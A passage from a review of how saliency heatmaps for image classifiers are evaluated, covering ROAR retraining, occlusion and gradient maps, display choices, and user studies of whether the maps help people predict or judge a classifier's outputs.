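The new network was trained on many altered images, so a fall in accuracy is more likely to mean that the images have lost useful information. The test takes a lot of computation, because each method needs a separate training run for each share of removed pixels. Comparing five methods at five shares takes 25 runs, before any repeats with different random starting weights.

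ROAR also measures the accuracy of a retrained network rather than the behaviour of the original classifier. Suppose that a classifier recognises dogs by their ears. A faithful map highlights the ears, so ROAR removes them from every image. The new network can learn to use the nose instead and lose no accuracy, so the faithful map gets a poor score. The OPPSD results described earlier have this limitation too.

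The shape of the removed region can also reveal the class. If the maps for dog photographs always highlight the whole dog, the gaps are dog-shaped, and the new network can learn to recognise the outline. Kuturin and colleagues show how readily a network learns from traces of image processing. In their original data, real photographs and AI-generated images had different file formats. A detector trained on those images scored 0.9999 out of 1 on test images with the same format difference, but only 0.7254 after they converted the generated images to the format of the real ones.

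### Similar predictions, different maps

In *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026) compared maps between networks rather than between methods. They used six pre-trained networks to predict people's judgements of the authenticity of 1,367 AI-generated images. For each network, they trained ten small prediction networks with different random starting weights and data splits. They made heatmaps with Grad-CAM, LIME and patch masking. The patch-masking maps averaged the effects of zeroing squares 3, 17 and 65 pixels wide, centred on each pixel in turn.

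A patch-masking map takes 150,528 forward passes for one image and one network. Running all 60 network versions took about two hours per image, so Re Depaolini and Hasson used only one version of each architecture when they compared these maps between architectures. For Grad-CAM, they could average ten maps per architecture.

The maps were typically stable between versions of the same architecture, but they generally agreed only weakly between architectures, even when the predictions were similarly accurate. The maps could still be faithful, because two networks can reach similar predictions from different parts of an image, and faithful maps should then differ. The comparison measures how consistent each method's maps are between networks, so it can't show whether Grad-CAM or patch masking was more faithful.

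Before making the Grad-CAM maps, Re Depaolini and Hasson removed feature maps whose removal improved the predictions for the images they wanted to explain. The heatmaps therefore describe the reduced networks rather than the original ones.

Retraining also changed the exact maps in the genomic experiment. When Sasse and colleagues trained the same network four times from different starting weights, the exact maps of different versions had an average correlation of only 0.58, lower than the 0.7 between the Taylor estimates and the exact maps of a single version. For a biologist who wants to learn about DNA, the error of the estimate may therefore matter less than the choice of network. The error still matters to a user who wants to explain one particular classifier, because variation between networks is irrelevant to that task.

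## Do people understand the approximate heatmaps as well as the exact ones?

Few studies have tested gradient-based and perturbation maps on people under the same conditions. In the most direct comparison, occlusion maps helped people predict a biased classifier's outputs more than gradient × input maps did, and SmoothGrad maps helped about as much as occlusion maps. The results also depend on how the maps look, which depends partly on how they are displayed.

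### Speckle, patches and colour scales

An occlusion map looks smooth mainly because neighbouring patches overlap. When a 29 × 29 patch moves by three pixels, about 90 per cent of the pixels under it stay the same, so the score usually changes only slightly. A gradient map has a separate score for every pixel, and neighbouring scores can differ in sign as well as size. Zhou and Kainz judged their one-gradient maps too noisy to interpret easily.

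Much of this difference comes from resolution, not the approximation. Zintgraf and colleagues found the signs in exact single-pixel maps hard to interpret, while scores computed from one gradient give a smooth map when summed over 29 × 29 patches. A study that compares a pixel-level gradient map with a patch-level occlusion map therefore tests the effects of resolution and approximation together.

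The colour scale also affects how people read a heatmap. Plotting software often stretches each map over the full range of colours, so a map whose largest drop is 0.01 can look as vivid as one whose largest drop is 0.9. On such a scale, one extreme pixel can make the rest of the map look blank. Clipping avoids this by giving every score above a limit the same colour. If one pixel scores 100 and the others score at most 5, clipping at 5 makes the others visible but hides that one pixel scored at least 20 times as high as any other.

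### Adding up positive and negative scores

Occlusion maps usually keep the signs of the scores. The gradient maps of Simonyan and colleagues show absolute values, and Grad-CAM uses a ReLU to set negative totals to zero. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI scans, uses absolute gradients for maps averaged across the output classes and a ReLU for the others.

These choices can change which region looks most important. The array below has two rows of pixel scores, divided into three regions of four pixels each.

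| | A | A | B | B | C | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 5 | −4 | 2 | 1 | −2 | −3 |
| Row 2 | −5 | 4 | 2 | 1 | −1 | −2 |

| Calculation | A | B | C | Highest region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add the scores | 0 | 6 | −8 | B |
| Add the scores, then take the absolute value | 0 | 6 | 8 | C |
| Take absolute values, then add them | 18 | 6 | 8 | A |
| Set negative scores to zero, then add | 9 | 6 | 0 | A |

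If the scores are one-gradient estimates, covering B should lower the output by 6, covering C should raise it by 8, and covering A should have no net effect. B is then the strongest evidence for the class, while C has the largest effect, whether positive or negative. A contains the pixels with the largest individual effects, but these cancel when a patch hides all four pixels. Viewers have to guess which of these a heatmap shows if it doesn't come with a description of how it was calculated.

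### Pooling gradients over superpixels

In *SWAG*, Hartley, Sidorov and colleagues tried to make gradient maps easier to read by giving each region one score. They argue that single pixels are too small for people to follow, while Grad-CAM's cells are so large that they can mislead. Their method divides the image into about 300 superpixels, takes the largest absolute gradient across the three colour channels at each pixel, and averages these values within each superpixel. It needs one forward and one backward pass. A variant draws the superpixel boundaries from the gradients instead of the image's colours.

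The table shows deletion scores on ImageNet, where lower is better, and computing times.

| Map | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | Seconds on ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAG | 0.092 | 0.119 | 0.18 |
| SWAG, boundaries from gradients | 0.073 | 0.095 | 0.10 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.105 | 0.142 | 0.03 |
| LIME | 0.105 | 0.125 | 4.76 |
| RISE | 0.116 | 0.124 | 17.48 |
| SWAG with plain gradients | 0.134 | 0.190 | – |
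| Bright spot in the centre | 0.153 | 0.177 | – |
| Guided backpropagation, not pooled | 0.051 | 0.074 | – |

SWAG did slightly better than LIME and RISE in a small fraction of the time. On photographs of birds and dogs, it also did better than Grad-CAM and LIME on ROAR, which removes pixels and retrains the network. Pooling worsened the underlying pixel map's deletion score but improved its ROAR score.

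These results depend on guided backpropagation, which discards negative signals at each ReLU during the backward pass. Hartley and colleagues' figures show that it has a large advantage over plain gradients, although they describe the advantage as marginal. With plain gradients on ResNet-50, SWAG did worse than simply highlighting the centre of the image. SWAG also averages absolute values, so its scores don't estimate the effect of hiding a superpixel.

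Hartley and colleagues did not test whether people understand these maps better. They avoided human evaluation because of confirmation bias, the tendency to accept what fits one's expectations. Superpixels make this bias a particular risk because their edges follow the objects in the photograph, so even random scores would produce a map made of object-shaped pieces.

### Predicting what the classifier will say

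In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) tested whether heatmaps help people learn how a classifier behaves. They recruited 1,150 people online and analyzed data from the 723 who passed screening, about 30 for each combination of method and image collection. Each participant saw only one kind of map.

In each of three sessions, participants studied five images with the classifier's predictions and heatmaps. They then predicted the classifier's output for seven new images without heatmaps. Half of the classifier's predictions were wrong in the two animal tasks, so participants could not score well just by naming the animal correctly. One group saw no heatmaps, and another saw maps of visually striking areas, made without using the classifier.

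The three tasks involved different problems:

- **Husky or wolf:** the classifier relied on the background, such as snow or grass.
- **Leaves:** the classifier distinguished two plant families by fine details such as veins and leaf edges.
- **Foxes:** ResNet-50 often confused kit foxes with red foxes.

The table gives each group's accuracy divided by that of the group without heatmaps, which was right about 62, 75 and 60 per cent of the time. An asterisk marks results reliably better than those without heatmaps.

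| Map | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Gradient × input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Map that ignores the classifier | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

Gradient × input is the closest of these methods to a one-gradient estimate of occlusion. On the husky task, people who had studied its maps were right about 66 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent for those who had studied occlusion maps. The study can't separate the effect of error in the estimate from the effect of speckle in a pixel-level map. Adding a group that saw gradient × input summed over occlusion-sized patches would separate the two.

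Colin and colleagues suggest that different maps suit features of different sizes. A plain gradient map breaks a broad area such as snow into many specks, which makes it hard to recognise as one feature. Occlusion and Grad-CAM maps show the area as a whole but are too coarse to pick out a leaf's veins. This fits the results on huskies, but the evidence from leaves is weak. SmoothGrad beat occlusion there by only about 2.4 percentage points, and with 30 people per group making 21 predictions each, chance alone typically produces a gap of about 2 points.

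They also call SmoothGrad the most useful method because it reliably helped on both huskies and leaves. Grad-CAM had the higher average over those two tasks, so the ranking depends on whether consistency or average benefit matters more.

No map reliably helped with the foxes. Colin and colleagues propose that a heatmap shows which parts of an image the classifier relies on, but not what it detects there. If a map highlights a fox's ears, the viewer still doesn't know whether their shape, size or colour matters. In line with this, maps were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked alike. An exact occlusion map also shows only the location.

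Methods with better deletion scores were not more useful, and may even have been slightly less useful. Simpler maps, measured by how well they compressed as image files, were more useful on the husky task, but the result on the leaf task was inconclusive. These correlations are tentative because each task had only six methods.

### Judging whether a prediction is right

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation scores*, showed 320 lay participants photographs with ResNet-34's predicted label and confidence, and asked them whether each label was correct. Some participants also saw a heatmap from Grad-CAM or Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the parts of an image that best preserve the class score. Others saw a heatmap from a separate network that finds the most striking object without using ResNet-34's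 decision.

| Help shown | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Striking object | 72.1% | 61.7% |

The three heatmaps did not differ reliably on ImageNet. For dog breeds, people who saw Extremal Perturbation maps did reliably worse than those who saw only the confidence. This comparison is only weak evidence about exact occlusion maps, because Extremal Perturbation optimises a mask instead of measuring the effect of each patch.

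Nguyen and colleagues also left out the plain gradient, integrated gradients and SHAP after a pilot study because they found the maps too noisy to be useful. Both remaining attribution maps were smooth. For Extremal Perturbation, Nguyen and colleagues added up four masks and blurred the result with a standard deviation of 9 per cent of the image's shorter side, or about 20 pixels for a 224 × 224 image.

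*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) compared Grad-CAM with BagNet, a classifier that collects evidence for each class from small regions and adds it up. BagNet's heatmaps are exact because they show the same evidence that the classifier adds. Each study had 50 participants. In one task, they saw a heatmap for each of four unnamed classes and had to pick the class the classifier had predicted. With BagNet, they only had to find the heatmap with the most evidence.

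For correctly classified birds, people chose the right class 50 per cent of the time with BagNet's exact heatmaps and 69 per cent with Grad-CAM's approximate ones, while guessing would give 25 per cent. The heatmaps explained different classifiers, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of approximation alone. But the BagNet score shows that people can struggle to read an exact map, probably because BagNet's maps for the leading classes look alike.

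Both kinds of heatmap also made wrong predictions convincing. When shown one prediction about a bird and its heatmap, participants accepted 67 per cent of the wrong predictions with Grad-CAM and 58 per cent with BagNet. So people's confidence in a map is poor evidence that they understand the classifier.

### Comparing heatmaps with human gaze

Stefani and colleagues compared heatmaps with records of where people look. They trained the networks to classify images without using the gaze data. They applied Grad-CAM, Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM to ResNet-50, and versions of LRP to a vision transformer and Vision Mamba, which processes image patches in sequence and carries information forward in an internal state.

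The gaze records came from three different settings. For the bird photographs, 25 non-experts compared two species and then had three seconds to classify one bird. A single radiologist read the 1,083 chest X-rays. Twenty people looked at 120 photographs of faces without being given a task.

Stefani and colleagues report that the convolutional network's maps were more diffuse and correlated well with gaze in general settings, while the transformer's maps highlighted small details. The Mamba maps matched gaze well on medical images but differed from it in intensity on natural images. Because the attribution methods differed between architectures, these differences could come from the methods or the architectures.

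Comparing Grad-CAM and Ablation-CAM maps on ResNet-50 cannot test the gradient approximation, because the model's last-layer gradients already give the exact score drops. Any difference between the maps comes from how the two methods scale their weights.

The choice of similarity score also matters. Stefani and colleagues set negative scores to zero and rescaled each map to sum to one before comparing them. For Mamba, one score showed almost complete overlap with gaze, while the linear correlation was close to zero. This can happen when both maps are nearly uniform. For example, if a gaze map of four regions has the values 0.26, 0.24, 0.26 and 0.24, and a heatmap has 0.26, 0.26, 0.24 and 0.24, their Jensen–Shannon similarity, which compares the two distributions, is 0.999 out of 1, but their correlation is zero.

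### Plausible maps and faithful maps

A match with human gaze shows that a map is plausible (it highlights what people would expect), but not that it is faithful. In the husky task, a faithful map should highlight snow or grass, but people asked to identify the animal would probably look at the animal. Comparisons with an object's outline, including the pointing scores on which AOSA-approx did well, have the same problem.

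The striking-object maps, by contrast, locate objects well but contain no information about how ResNet-34 reached its decision. People did about as well with them as with Grad-CAM. Nguyen and colleagues also found at most a weak correlation (0.22) between how well a heatmap located the object and how accurately people judged the prediction. In HIVE, Kim, Meister and colleagues found almost no correlation between localisation quality and people's confidence in the prediction.

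Gaze data are more informative when other tests have already shown that a map is faithful, because a mismatch between the map and where people look then suggests that the classifier uses different parts of the image than people do. Without such tests, a mismatch could equally mean that the map is wrong.

### Are cleaner maps better explanations?

In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) asked 65 graduate students with computer vision experience to rate plain gradient maps from three versions of each network. The first version was trained normally, the second was trained adversarially on images altered to cause errors, and the third combined adversarial training with a filter that blurs the feature maps inside the network.

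Participants rated on a five-point scale whether a map gave enough information to understand the decision. The average rose from 2.08 with ordinary training to 3.33 with adversarial training and blurring. Average trust in the classification rose from 2.02 to 3.14. When comparing maps side by side, 58 per cent of participants found those from the blurred networks easiest to understand, and 15 per cent chose those from the ordinary networks.

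These ratings show that people prefer cleaner maps, but Bhusal and colleagues did not test whether participants could predict the classifier's behaviour. Trust also rose even though the networks' accuracy on ordinary images fell from 89.9 to 80.3 per cent on pictures of clothing and from 90.9 to 80.8 per cent on CIFAR-10, the two collections used in the user study. The new networks withstood deliberate attacks much better, but participants did not know which network had produced each map. A faithfulness score based on removing pixels improved only slightly, from 0.22 to 0.23 and from 0.20 to 0.24.

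Colin and colleagues' results are stronger evidence for smoothing, because they kept the classifier the same and measured how well people predicted its output. SmoothGrad was clearly more useful than the plain gradient when the classifier relied on a broad background (1.20 against 1.06), but it had no advantage on leaves, where the classifier used fine details. Cleaner maps therefore seem to help only when the smoothing suits the size of the features.

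Mehrpanah and colleagues object that speckle can reflect how the classifier behaves. For example, the four scores in region A of the array above average to zero, so a blurred map leaves the region blank. Yet slightly raising the pixels with positive scores and slightly lowering those with negative scores could change the output considerably. A classifier that responds to fine texture could depend on such a pattern.

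Zero is the correct first-order estimate of the effect of covering the whole region with a patch, and the speckle distracts viewers who want to know that effect. But the speckle may be the most important part of the map for viewers looking for sensitivity to texture or to small deliberate changes. Showing the signed pixel scores beside the regional totals would let viewers see both.
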